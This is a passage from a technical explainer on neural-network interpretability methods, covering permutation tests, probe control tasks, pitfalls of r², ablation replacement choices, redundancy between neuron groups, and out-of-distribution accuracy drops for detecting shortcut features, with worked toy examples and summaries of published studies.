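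A permutation test supplies the comparison without any formula. The investigator shuffles the feature values across inputs, repeats the entire search, records the best r², and does this many times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calculates the p-value as

(1 + number of shuffled results at least as good as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If 12 of 999 shuffles do at least as well as the real data, the p-value is 13/1,000. Shuffling only after choosing the best unit would not account for the inflation from the search. Because shuffling breaks every relation between features and activations, the test can't distinguish a direct match from an inherited one, such as group C's match with s, which would pass easily.

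*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) tests whether a neuron's match with a concept stands out both among all neurons and among all concepts. The calculation assumes that scores for different concepts are independent, which is unlikely if the concepts are correlated.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, artificial copies that preserve the correlations between features but have no direct relation to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its copy. The paper suggests reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". This overstates the guarantee, because the method limits the expected proportion of false discoveries over repeated studies, not the proportion in any one list. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the features vary together.

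The choice of inputs can also raise a score. Oikarinen and colleagues note that neurons with very high correlations on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs can have low F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed instances.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Control tasks test whether a probe has learned something other than the feature it is supposed to find. The investigator gives each distinct word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same probe to predict it. Cavus and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes can reach high accuracy on such tasks. A held-out test wouldn't catch memorisation, because a probe that has memorised the labels of common words will also get them right in new sentences. A control used for AlphaZero gave each chess position a random number. It is a weaker test of memorisation because memorising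 those numbers doesn't help the probe predict the number for a new position.

If a probe predicts a grammatical feature with 95% accuracy and random labels with 90%, most of its success may come from identifying the word. But the network itself might use word identity to compute the grammatical feature, and a high score on random labels doesn't rule this out.

*Dead Salmons* also recommends comparison with networks whose weights have been randomised. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show activity because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Running the whole method on many randomised networks gives the distribution of scores that occurs without training. Features that are easy to calculate from the input will often score well in these networks too, because random weights preserve much of the input.

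Suppose a heuristic has an R² of 0.30 in untrained networks and 0.35 in the trained one. Training then accounts for little of the alignment, but the trained network may still use information that was there from the start. A network with all its weights randomised can also be too weak a baseline. Partly trained networks, or networks with only some layers randomised, are often more informative.

### Signs and unused variance

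Squaring a correlation removes its sign, which matters most when researchers average results. If a unit correlates with a feature at +0.5 in half of the datasets and −0.5 in the other half, its average correlation is zero but its average r² is 0.25. Noise also raises the average r². On samples of 20 inputs, unrelated units have an average r² of 1/19, or about 0.05. Reporting r with its sign avoids both problems. The sign still doesn't show whether the unit pushes the network towards an answer or away from it, because that depends on the weights in later layers.

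A feature can also explain most of a unit's variance without affecting the output. For example, if the next layer adds the units f + 3g and f − 3g, the g terms cancel, even though g accounts for 90% of each unit's variance.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network reported both correctly on new data, computing each as a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. Yet the simple feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the complicated one for about 5%. Even units that carried information about the complicated feature tended to vary more with the simple one.

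The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first. Training on the complicated feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the simple feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, suggests more speculatively that the most interesting signals in the brain may also lie in components with little variance. Held-out data and permutation tests don't help, because both percentages are correct. Finding out how much each feature matters requires changing the activations and observing the output.

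### When a low r² misses an encoding

The opposite error is to conclude from a low r² that a unit or group doesn't encode a feature. Suppose a unit in the toy network outputs the product cs, which is +1 when the two features agree and −1 when they disagree. Its correlation with each feature is zero, both in and out of distribution. A regression on both features together also has an R² of zero, although they determine the unit's output exactly. Adding the product to the regression raises R² to one, but the investigator has to think of including it.

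A more flexible probe can find such combinations, but it may do the calculation itself, as with the routing solvers. A network can use several methods to calculate whether exactly one of two properties holds, and a linear fit cannot convert one method into another. As a compromise, Lampinen and colleagues included all of these methods in the regression, which accounted for part of the gap between simple and complicated features.

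An encoding spread over many units is also easy to miss. If each of 100 units outputs the same feature, with variance 1, plus independent noise, with variance 99, each has an r² of only 0.01. Averaging the units cuts the noise variance to 0.99 and raises the r² to 1/1.99, or about 0.50. With 10,000 such units, the r² of the average would be 0.99. A search that discards every unit with an r² below 0.05 would miss nearly all of them.

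Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example of this: homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Without the key, an investigator would find almost no correlation between the encrypted values and the quantities they stand for, even though every step of the calculation depends on those quantities.

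## What ablating a group of neurons measures

Ablation doesn't require the investigator to know how a group's activations encode anything. The investigator replaces the activations, runs the network on the test inputs again and counts the correct answers. The drop for a group G is

D(G) = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy with G replaced.

If R₁ to Rₖ are random groups of the same size in the same layer, the excess drop is

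E(G) = D(G) − [D(R₁) + … + D(Rₖ)]/k.

The spread of the drops caused by ablating random groups matters as well as their average. If the average is 3 points but some random groups cause drops of 15, a drop of 12 points is unremarkable. With 19 random groups, the group under test has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest drop by luck alone, so if it does cause the largest drop, the p-value is 0.05.

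An ablation can change many answers without changing accuracy. If it turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. Counting the changed answers reveals this, as does measuring the probability the network gives to each correct answer, which can fall long before the answer changes.

### Choosing the replacement values

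Besides zero ablation and mean ablation, which uses each unit's average over a dataset, two other replacements are common. Resampling uses the group's activations on another input, chosen at random. Counterfactual replacement uses the group's activations on a version of the same input altered so that a different answer is correct. This last method is not strictly ablation, because the new values carry information about the current input, namely the wrong answer to it.

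This choice can matter more than which group is ablated. In distribution, the toy network with b = 0.5 always follows group C and gets every answer right. The middle column of the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing C. The last column gives the drop for a variant in which C outputs c + 4 and the next layer subtracts the 4, so the intact network behaves exactly as before.

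| Replacement | C outputs c | C outputs c + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 50 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Resampling | 50 | 50 |
| Counterfactual | 100 | 100 |

With C silenced, the network uses the shortcut, which is right 95% of the time. In the variant, zero ablation also removes the constant 4, but the next layer still subtracts 4, so the network outputs −1 for every input. The extra 45-point loss in accuracy comes from removing the constant, not from removing the information in C. Mean ablation avoids this error because it keeps the constant.

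Resampling keeps C's output as strong as before but makes it unrelated to the input, so C overrides the shortcut with a random answer. Counterfactual replacement makes C push toward the wrong answer every time. The drop of 5 points measures how well the network performs without C, and the drop of 50 measures how much its answers depend on C being right. Both measurements are correct, and a paper that reports only "the effect of ablating C" leaves out half of the result. Replacing group S causes no drop under any of the four methods, since S never outweighs C.

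The usual objection to ablation is that it puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, where its behaviour may be meaningless. Mean ablation only partly solves this. Group C outputs +1 or −1, for example, so mean ablation sets it to zero, a value it never produces. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found similar neurons in real networks, whose activations have two peaks, neither at zero. They propose "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value.

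They reason that replacing a neuron's output with a constant does two kinds of damage. It removes the neuron's information, which lowers performance by the same amount whatever the constant. It also adds noise by moving the network away from its usual states, which lowers performance more for some constants than for others. The constant that causes the smallest drop should therefore come closest to measuring the effect of losing the information alone. This is a sensible working rule, but it can fail when a constant pushes the network towards the answer that is most often correct in the test data.

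Pochinkov and colleagues compared the methods on randomly chosen attention neurons. Ablating half of these neurons reduced the language model Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next word from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation. Resampling reduced it to between 18% and 27%. In an image model, the three constants gave almost identical results, and the choice of constant mattered less than which neurons were randomly selected. Resampling did so badly partly because of the experiment's design, which took replacement activations from random characters, random words, machine-written text or random pixels. Activations from ordinary inputs would be less unusual for the network, but they would still supply false information.

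Whether an effect appears can also depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation. In a small experiment posted on an online forum, someone trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b and found a feature that fires when a word or phrase recurs. Setting one attention head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. But for a different head and feature, both methods cut the activation by about 30%.

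The experiment does not establish that the 57% was an artefact, because it took the mean over the same test prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If the head signals repetition, its average output on such prompts carries that signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place. A mean over prompts without repetition would have distinguished the two explanations. The experiment covers one layer of one model and did not try resampling, so it settles little about the head, but it does show that "mean ablation" is an incomplete description unless one knows which inputs were averaged.

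### Removing units together

Suppose groups A and B both output the core feature c, and the network answers with the sign of A + B. Removing either group does not change the network's accuracy, because the other still supplies the answer, but removing both reduces accuracy to chance. An investigator who tests the groups one at a time will conclude that neither matters. This is why researchers ablate all the units of a proposed group at once, as with the six neurons of the "an" community.

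The interaction between two groups measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

I(A, B) = D(A and B together) − D(A) − D(B).

Zero ablation gives the following drops and interactions, in percentage points, for four small networks whose correct answers are +1 and −1 equally often:

| Network | D(A) | D(B) | D(both) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both output c | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
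| A is group C, B is group S, b = 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| A outputs a random sign u, B outputs cu, a later layer multiplies them | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| A adds 3g, B subtracts 3g, a third group adds c | 50 | 50 | 0 | −100 |

A positive interaction is a sign of redundancy. In the second row, the shortcut can replace the core feature on 95% of inputs, so the groups are nearly redundant even though they compute different things. In the third row, each group is useless without the other, so removing both does no more harm than removing either one.

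The last row is the most misleading. Here g is a random sign unrelated to the answer, and the two groups cancel each other exactly. Removing only one group leaves the other to overwhelm c, so each looks essential, even though the network performs just as well with both removed. A large drop from ablating one group therefore doesn't prove that the group contributes anything useful.

The limit on how far accuracy can fall also affects interactions. On a yes/no task, accuracy can fall only 50 points before it reaches chance. If ablating either of two unrelated groups lowers accuracy by 40 points, ablating both can't lower it by much more than 50, so the interaction will be around −30 because of this limit alone.

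Redundancy comes in degrees, and accuracy is too coarse to show them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. The neurons fall into clusters, and those in one cluster respond as waves of the same frequency. In the idealised model that McCracken and colleagues analyse, a cluster with frequency f gives each candidate answer a score of

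cos(2πfd/n),

where d is the distance between the candidate and the correct answer. The network adds the scores of all its clusters and picks the highest. Every cluster gives the correct answer the maximum score of 1, but each gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding clusters widens the gap between the correct answer and its nearest rival.

Suppose n = 11 and the clusters have frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer then scores 3 and the best wrong answer 1.11, a gap of 1.89. Removing the third cluster reduces the gap to 0.74, and removing the first as well reduces it to 0.16. Accuracy stays at 100% until the last cluster is removed, when it falls to one in eleven. In a real network, noise would start to cause errors before then, but an investigator who looked only at accuracy could still remove two of the three clusters without noticing any effect.

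A backup may also stay inactive until the group it replaces stops firing. Suppose group A supplies the answer on every input, and a later group B supplies it only when A is inactive. Zero ablation of A triggers B, so accuracy doesn't change. Resampling keeps A active, so B stays off and accuracy falls to 50%. Researchers can detect this compensation by recording the later units before and after the ablation. They can also measure A's direct contribution by holding those units at their original values while removing A. Dropout, a training method that turns off random units, is an obvious source of backups because the network has to learn to work without those units. But Pochinkov and colleagues note that redundancy is common even in language models trained without dropout.

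### Inferring importance from many ablations

With more than a few units, ablating pairs isn't enough, because three groups may each be able to do the same job. The exhaustive solution is to ablate every combination. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, using a small network that answers questions about 350 animals. The network receives an animal and one of 36 kinds of question, such as which category the animal belongs to. They ablated all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations of the 24 units in the layer that represents the kind of question.

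They describe each combination by a mask, a list with a 1 for every unit kept and a 0 for every unit set to zero. Ordinary ablation asks how accurate the network is under a given mask. Nam and colleagues turn the question round and ask which masks are likely, given that the network answered correctly. If all masks are equally likely beforehand and p is the accuracy under a mask, they give that mask a weight of

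p/(1 − p)

and divide by the total of all the weights to get a probability. A strict application of Bayes' rule would use p itself, but then a mask with 95% accuracy would count less than twice as much as one with 50%. The odds make it count 19 times as much. The choice is practical rather than principled, and the results depend on it.

Let q be the probability that a unit is present in a mask drawn from this distribution. A unit that makes no difference has a q of 0.5. Nam and colleagues define its importance as one minus the entropy of q:

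1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The score is 0 when q is 0.5 and 1 when q is 0 or 1. A unit needed for the task and one that interferes with it can score equally high, so the reader has to look at q to tell them apart.

The method's joint distribution over masks can reveal redundancy that is almost invisible in the scores for single units. Suppose accuracy is 95% with at least one of two redundant units present and 50% with neither. The three masks that keep at least one unit each have a weight of 19, and the mask that removes both has a weight of 1, for a total of 58. Each unit is absent with probability 20/58, or 34%, which gives it an importance of only 0.07, compared with 0.71 for a unit with no backup. But both units are absent with probability 1/58, or 1.7%, whereas the figure would be 12% if their absences were independent.

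In the animal network, a unit's importance correlated with its activation at 0.66, but many strongly active units had low importance. Knowing whether one unit was present reduced the uncertainty about which kind of question the network could answer by about 4%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by 83%. The units interacted little on any one kind of question. Dependencies between them accounted for less than 5% of the entropy, so most of the information comes from many small contributions added together.

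The exact calculation for 24 units took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor, and each further unit doubles the number of masks. Nam and colleagues trained a second network to sample good masks, which needed about 1% of the computation and came close to the exact answer, with small but detectable errors. They concede that this approach also gets harder as units are added. Even with more computation, the method measures a unit's importance mostly in badly damaged networks, because the average mask deletes half of the layer when all masks are equally likely beforehand. The method also uses only zero ablation.

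### Clusters in image classifiers

In 2021, Hod and colleagues ran an early large test of whether a discovery method, in this case spectral clustering, picks out groups that matter. They clustered the neurons of networks trained on handwritten digits, on small photographs in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and on the larger ImageNet collection. When a cluster spanned several layers, they split it by layer. They ablated each group by setting all the weights into and out of it to zero, and called the loss of accuracy on test images the group's importance. They then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

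They measured a group's coherence in several ways. One measure was the largest loss of accuracy for any class minus the smallest. Ablating a group that only helps recognise ships should lower accuracy on ships and leave the other classes unaffected. They also generated an image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible, on the theory that units with related functions should respond to the same image, and checked how confidently the network classified it.

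The Fisher statistic combines the results for a network's groups. Each real group is ranked against its random ones, and the rank is converted to a percentile p, where a low p means the group is unusually important. The statistic is the average of −ln p over the real groups. With 19 random groups per real group, p runs from 0.025 for first place to 0.975 for last, and a clustering no better than chance scores 0.98 on average.

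A separate effect measure compares sizes instead of ranks. For a group with a drop of x and random groups with an average drop of μ, it is

2x/(x + μ),

averaged over the groups. It equals 1 when a real group does as much damage as a typical random one and can't exceed 2.

The two figures often support opposite conclusions. For a VGG-type network trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered as a whole by its weights, the Fisher statistic for importance was 1.50, well above chance, but the effect measure was 0.682. This can happen when a clustering finds more important groups than chance would, but most of its groups matter less than random ones. Suppose that four of ten groups rank first, each doing three times the damage of an average random group, and the other six rank last, each doing a tenth of it. Each first-place group contributes 3.69 to the Fisher statistic and each last-place group 0.03, for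 an average of 1.49. Their effect measures are 1.5 and 0.18, for an average of 0.71. Both averages are close to the real results.

The clusters can do more total damage than the random groups even when the effect measure is below 1. In the hypothetical case, their average drop is 1.26 times that of the random groups. The measure doesn't reflect this because a harmless group lowers it by a full point, while even a very damaging one raises it by less. It describes the typical cluster, so it would have been useful to report the average excess drop as well.

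The same pattern was common across the 20 combinations of network and clustering method in which Hod and colleagues tested importance. The Fisher statistic was above 0.98 in all 20, ranging from 1.10 to 2.54, but the effect measure was above 1 in only seven.

Many clusters do less damage than random groups, possibly because ablating a cluster concentrates the damage. Imagine a layer of 100 units that carries out ten functions, each using ten units and handling a tenth of the inputs. If a function fails as soon as it loses one unit, ablating a whole cluster disables one function, while ablating ten random units disables 6.7 on average. If a function fails only after losing more than half of its units, ablating the cluster still disables one function, but ablating ten random units almost never disables any. The clustering is perfect in both cases, yet the excess drop is strongly negative in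 the first and positive in the second, so a negative excess drop is weak evidence against a group.

The results on coherence were mixed. In all 20 combinations, the effect measure for the range across classes was below 1, so damage from the clusters fell more evenly on the classes than damage from random groups. Less total damage explains only part of this, since the range was also narrower in an ImageNet network where the clusters did more damage than random groups. The generated images gave somewhat better results. In most networks, a single image could excite a real group more strongly than a random group, though the network did not consistently classify such images with more confidence. Hod and colleagues found no clear difference overall between clusters built from weights and clusters built from correlated activations. The activation-based clusters were much easier to excite only in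 the CIFAR-10 network, and part of that advantage may be circular, since the method groups units that already activate together.

### Cognitive domains in language models

A drop in accuracy on one task, such as addition, can come from general damage to the model. If a group of neurons keeps the signals in a layer at a reasonable size, removing it will harm addition, but also grammar and everything else. Ablating random groups for comparison doesn't rule this out, because few of them will contain such neurons. A better control is to test the same ablation on tasks that the group should not affect.

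Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They collected 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. The product estimates how much the answer depends on the neuron. They did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores for each task, which was about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons.

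They then tested the neurons chosen for one task on a different task, replacing those neurons' activations with their values on the altered prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Replacing the activations of neurons chosen for language tasks lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in the other domains. The separation was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

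Han and colleagues repeated the test with mean and zero ablation on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell of the table gives the drop on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the drop on tasks in other domains:

| Neurons chosen for | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
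| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Ablating the neurons lowers performance more within their own domain in every cell, so the conclusion that they are specialised doesn't depend on the method, but the size of the effect does. Counterfactual replacement gives drops within a domain that are two to eight times as large as those from the other methods, because it feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer. The headline figure of 25.9 points therefore measures how far these neurons can push the models towards a wrong answer, rather than how much the models lose without them. That loss may be as little as two points for physical reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B.

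The comparison with other domains is in one respect a stricter control than random neurons, because both sets of neurons scored high on some task. But Han and colleagues report no random groups, so we can't calculate excess drops from their figures. Tasks within a domain also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with reasoning. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question, and some of the shared neurons may be involved in processing that template.

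Two checks weigh against that explanation, though both concern which neurons the tasks share, not the damage from ablation. Measures of prompt similarity recovered the four domains much less well than neuron overlap did. In GPT-2, an older model that fails nearly all of the reasoning tasks, the same procedure separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from one another.

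### Size, activity and what ablation leaves out

Ablating a larger group of neurons causes a larger performance drop, but one less specific to a single domain. As Han and colleagues widened their selection in Qwen2.5-32B from the top 0.05% of neurons to the top 5%, the drop within a domain rose from 15.0 to 43.0 points, while the drop on other domains rose from about 1.2 to 16.6, so the ratio between them fell from 12.9 to 2.6. Researchers can therefore make a group look more important by enlarging it, or more specialised by shrinking it. They can address the first problem by comparing the group with random groups of the same size, and the second by reporting the drops over a range of sizes, as Han and colleagues did.

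A curve of accuracy against the number of features ablated also shows how widely a function is spread across the network. In the experiment on Gemma-2-2b, ablating the five autoencoder features most closely tied to repetition lowered accuracy at copying repeated words by 2.6 points. Ablating the top 50 lowered it by 10.1 points, while ablating 50 random features lowered it by less than one point. Together, these results suggest that many features each contribute a little to copying. The five-feature result alone could be mistaken for a minor effect, and the 50-feature result alone for a compact mechanism.

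Random groups matched to the tested group for size and layer can still differ from it in activity. Setting a unit to zero changes the next layer's input by the unit's activation times its outgoing weights, so with equal weights, the change is a hundred times as large for a unit with an activation of 10 as for one at 0.1. For this reason alone, discovery methods that start from strongly active units will tend to find groups whose ablation causes large drops in performance. Investigators can draw the random groups from units with similar average activations or, for mean ablation, similar variance. They can also add a random change of the same overall size to the layer and measure how much performance drops.

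Even with good controls, a drop doesn't show what a group computes. In the toy network, a drop of 5 points doesn't show that group C is connected with the core feature. Using other test data can change the size of the drop considerably, but it wouldn't show what the group computes either.

Breaking the performance drop down by class or task narrows down what the neurons might do, but the investigator chooses the categories. Han and colleagues can call a set of neurons "physical reasoning neurons" because they chose tasks about floating, melting and bouncing, and a different selection of tasks might have divided the same neurons differently. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify a group's task, and recommend it for finding groups worth studying further.

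## Why the accuracy drop is measured out of distribution

The core feature and the shortcut agree on 95% of the toy network's training inputs, so a network gives nearly the same answers on those inputs whichever feature it relies on. To find out which one it uses, researchers ablate a group of neurons and measure accuracy on inputs where the features disagree more often.

The argument for measuring the accuracy drop out of distribution (OOD) assumes that several mechanisms give the same answer on training data, so when a network loses one, the others hide the loss. On OOD data the mechanisms give different answers, so the drop in accuracy should show which one the network was relying on. This inference also depends on the usually unstated assumption that the network relies on the same mechanism for both kinds of input.

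### The drops in the toy network

The toy network answers with the sign of C + bS, and the table gives its accuracy for two values of b. Removing a group here means setting its output to zero.

| Network | In distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.8, intact | 100% | 100% |
| b = 0.8, C removed | 95% | 50% |
| b = 0.8, S removed | 100% | 100% |
| b = 1.2, intact | 95% | 50% |
| b = 1.2, C removed | 95% | 50% |
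| b = 1.2, S removed | 100% | 100% |

With b = 0.8, removing group C lowers accuracy by 5 points in distribution and 50 points OOD. Both drops occur because the network, without C, follows S and is wrong wherever the features disagree. If the features disagreed on every test example, the drop would be 100 points. The size of the drop therefore depends on the test set as well as the network, and two OOD drops are comparable only if they are measured on the same data.

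An investigator who knew both features could measure the 100-point drop without OOD data by testing only the 5% of familiar inputs on which the features disagree. But a test set of 200 familiar inputs would contain only about ten of these, and the resulting 5-point drop over the whole set can easily be hard to distinguish from the drops that random groups cause. If the features never disagreed in training, there would be no such inputs, and removing either group would not lower accuracy in distribution, whatever the value of b.

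With b = 1.2, the network's output follows S whenever S and C disagree, so removing C does not lower accuracy on either kind of data. Because C encodes the correct label perfectly, an investigator who relied on a probe might wrongly conclude that the network had solved the task. Removing S raises accuracy from 95% to 100% in distribution and from 50% to 100% out of distribution.

A rise in OOD accuracy after ablation is therefore also evidence that a group is important. By the definition of D(G), S has an OOD drop of −50 points. A ranking from the largest drop to the smallest would put S last, below groups that do nothing, even though S alone determines the network's answers. Researchers need to report the sign as well as the size of the change, and look for large changes in both directions.

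### Raising accuracy by removing units

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues created a real case that resembles the toy network with b = 1.2. They trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifier on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

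They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the classifier and kept the 67 with the largest effects. After looking at the text that most strongly activated each one, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy on the balanced set by 26.6 points, to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. They call this method SHIFT, and it uses no labels from the balanced set. The people choosing the features didn't need to know beforehand that gender was the problem, but they had to recognise it when they saw it.

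For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set's gender labels to choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these also gave an accuracy of 88.5%, so human judgement worked about as well as the labels for choosing features. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the labels gave only 75.5%, so a function that looks spread out in one kind of unit can be concentrated in another. Their main results don't include removing random sets of 55 features, but doing so would be unlikely to reduce the match with gender so selectively.

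Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, found similar rises without knowing which shortcut to look for. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the model's most confident answer, right or wrong, and removed the highest-scoring neurons in a single layer. This raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on yes/no reading questions from 70.5% to 78.1%. Removing random neurons left it at 70.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 82.4%, again with no change from random removal.

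Ali and colleagues explain the rise in accuracy by proposing that the removed neurons carry mechanisms that suit particular datasets and cause errors elsewhere. The results are weaker evidence for this than for the claim that the neurons were harmful. They chose the layer and the proportion of neurons to remove by trying more than 250 combinations on about ten examples from the target task, and in some layers the same procedure lowered accuracy. Accuracy did rise on separate test questions, but a search for helpful removals will find harmful neurons whatever the reason for the harm. Showing that the same neurons help on another dataset would be much better evidence that they are specialised. SHIFT comes closer to identifying the cause, because the removed features concern gender and removing them reduced the influence of gender.

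### Separate subnetworks for core and shortcut features

The toy network keeps its two features in separate groups, so an investigator can remove one without touching the other. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that small trained networks can divide this way without being designed to. In one experiment, each input was a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature, which determined the label, was the product of ten of these numbers. The shortcut was the product of four others and agreed with the label on 90% of inputs. Late in training, some neurons had large weights on the ten core numbers and others had large weights on the four shortcut numbers. The shortcut neurons remained after the network had learned the core feature. When the shortcut agreed with the label on only about 60% of inputs, the shortcut faded during training.

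To explain why a useless-looking shortcut persists, Qiu and colleagues analyse a simplified network much like the toy one. Suppose it gives C a weight of u and S a weight of v, so that b = v/u. If training minimises the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident answers, the loss in the toy network's training distribution is

−0.95 log φ(u + v) − 0.05 log φ(u − v), where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The first term covers inputs where the features agree, and the second covers inputs where they disagree. Before the network has learned the core feature, u is zero and the best v is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. As u grows, the best v falls, until both equal 1.8. At that point b drops below 1 and the network starts to follow the core feature. When u is 5, the best v is still about 1.5, so b is 0.3. Increasing u further barely changes the best v. The network now gets every answer right, but keeping S still lowers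 its loss slightly, because S makes it more confident on the 95% of inputs where the features agree. The finished network therefore contains both mechanisms, as the first premise requires.

The evidence from the trained networks comes mainly from their weights, not from ablation. In image classifiers, where a neuron's weights are harder to interpret, Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut. Few neurons had large weights both times. Refitting the last layer on balanced data reduced the weights on shortcut neurons and improved accuracy, much as lowering b would in the toy network.

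Larger networks may not divide so cleanly into neurons that respond to a shortcut and neurons that don't. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), a network learned to recognise skin cancer from photographs in which a coloured calibration patch appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. It recognised 57% of malignant lesions in ordinary test photographs, but only 37% when the researchers added a patch. They then removed the neurons in the last hidden layer that responded mainly to the patch, defined as those with more than 70% of their active image region on it. This raised recognition of malignant lesions with patches from 37% to only 40%.

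Le and colleagues had much more success refitting the last layer on balanced data, which raised the figure to 71%. On average, the neurons still in use responded to the patch as much as before, so the improvement seems to have come from combining neurons differently. They also trained a mask on data without the benign patched images to switch off connections throughout the network. Patches then made little difference to the recognition of malignant lesions, but recognition of those without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Some of the removed connections may have carried information about both patches and cancer, although removing so many could also have done some general damage. They couldn't find a clear set of neurons for the shortcut in vision transformers, which are image models built around attention heads.

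Mechanisms can also depend on one another. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found subnetworks within a single fine-tuned language model that did equally well on familiar data but generalised very differently. All of the subnetworks shared a set of attention heads that formed early and computed shallow features, and the model learned to generalise by adding heads that used the output of these shared ones. This differs from a possibility they had considered, that separate subnetworks compete during training until one wins.

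The sign of an OOD effect does not always show which feature a group carries. Suppose that in a variant of the toy network, S outputs the shortcut s, a group P outputs the product cs, and a later layer multiplies the two. The result is s × cs = c, so the network is always right. Removing S lowers OOD accuracy by 50 points, even though S carries only the shortcut. The drop correctly shows that the network depends on S, but an investigator who assumed that removing a shortcut group always raises OOD accuracy would mislabel S as a core-feature group.

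### Where the argument can fail

If an intact network's OOD accuracy is already near chance, ablation can't lower it much. Suppose a network has learned only the shortcut and answers with the sign of S. Its accuracy is 95% in distribution and 50% OOD. Resampling S removes the network's only mechanism and lowers its in-distribution accuracy by 45 points, but its OOD accuracy stays at 50%. Comparing the network's answers with each candidate rule, as well as with the correct labels, reveals the effect. In this example, the ablation lowers agreement with the shortcut on OOD inputs from 100% to 50%.

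The investigator also has to choose the OOD data, which normally means having a shortcut in mind. Suppose the toy network has a third group, T, which outputs a feature t, and the network answers with the sign of C + T + 0.8S. The investigator knows about s and breaks its link with the label, but t still agrees with the label on every test input. Removing C then does not lower OOD accuracy, because T gives the same answers. If the investigator also breaks the link between t and the label, removing C lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%. A small OOD drop may therefore mean only that the test set left another shortcut intact. Several OOD sets, each breaking a different relation, give a better test than one.

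The assumption that the network uses the same mechanism on both kinds of data can also be false. Some of the bracket models follow the first-symbol rule only OOD. Ablating the mechanism behind that rule could have a large effect OOD, but this wouldn't show that the mechanism decides answers on familiar strings. An OOD drop shows only what the network depends on for those OOD inputs. Extending the conclusion to the training distribution requires evidence that the network handles both kinds of data in the same way.

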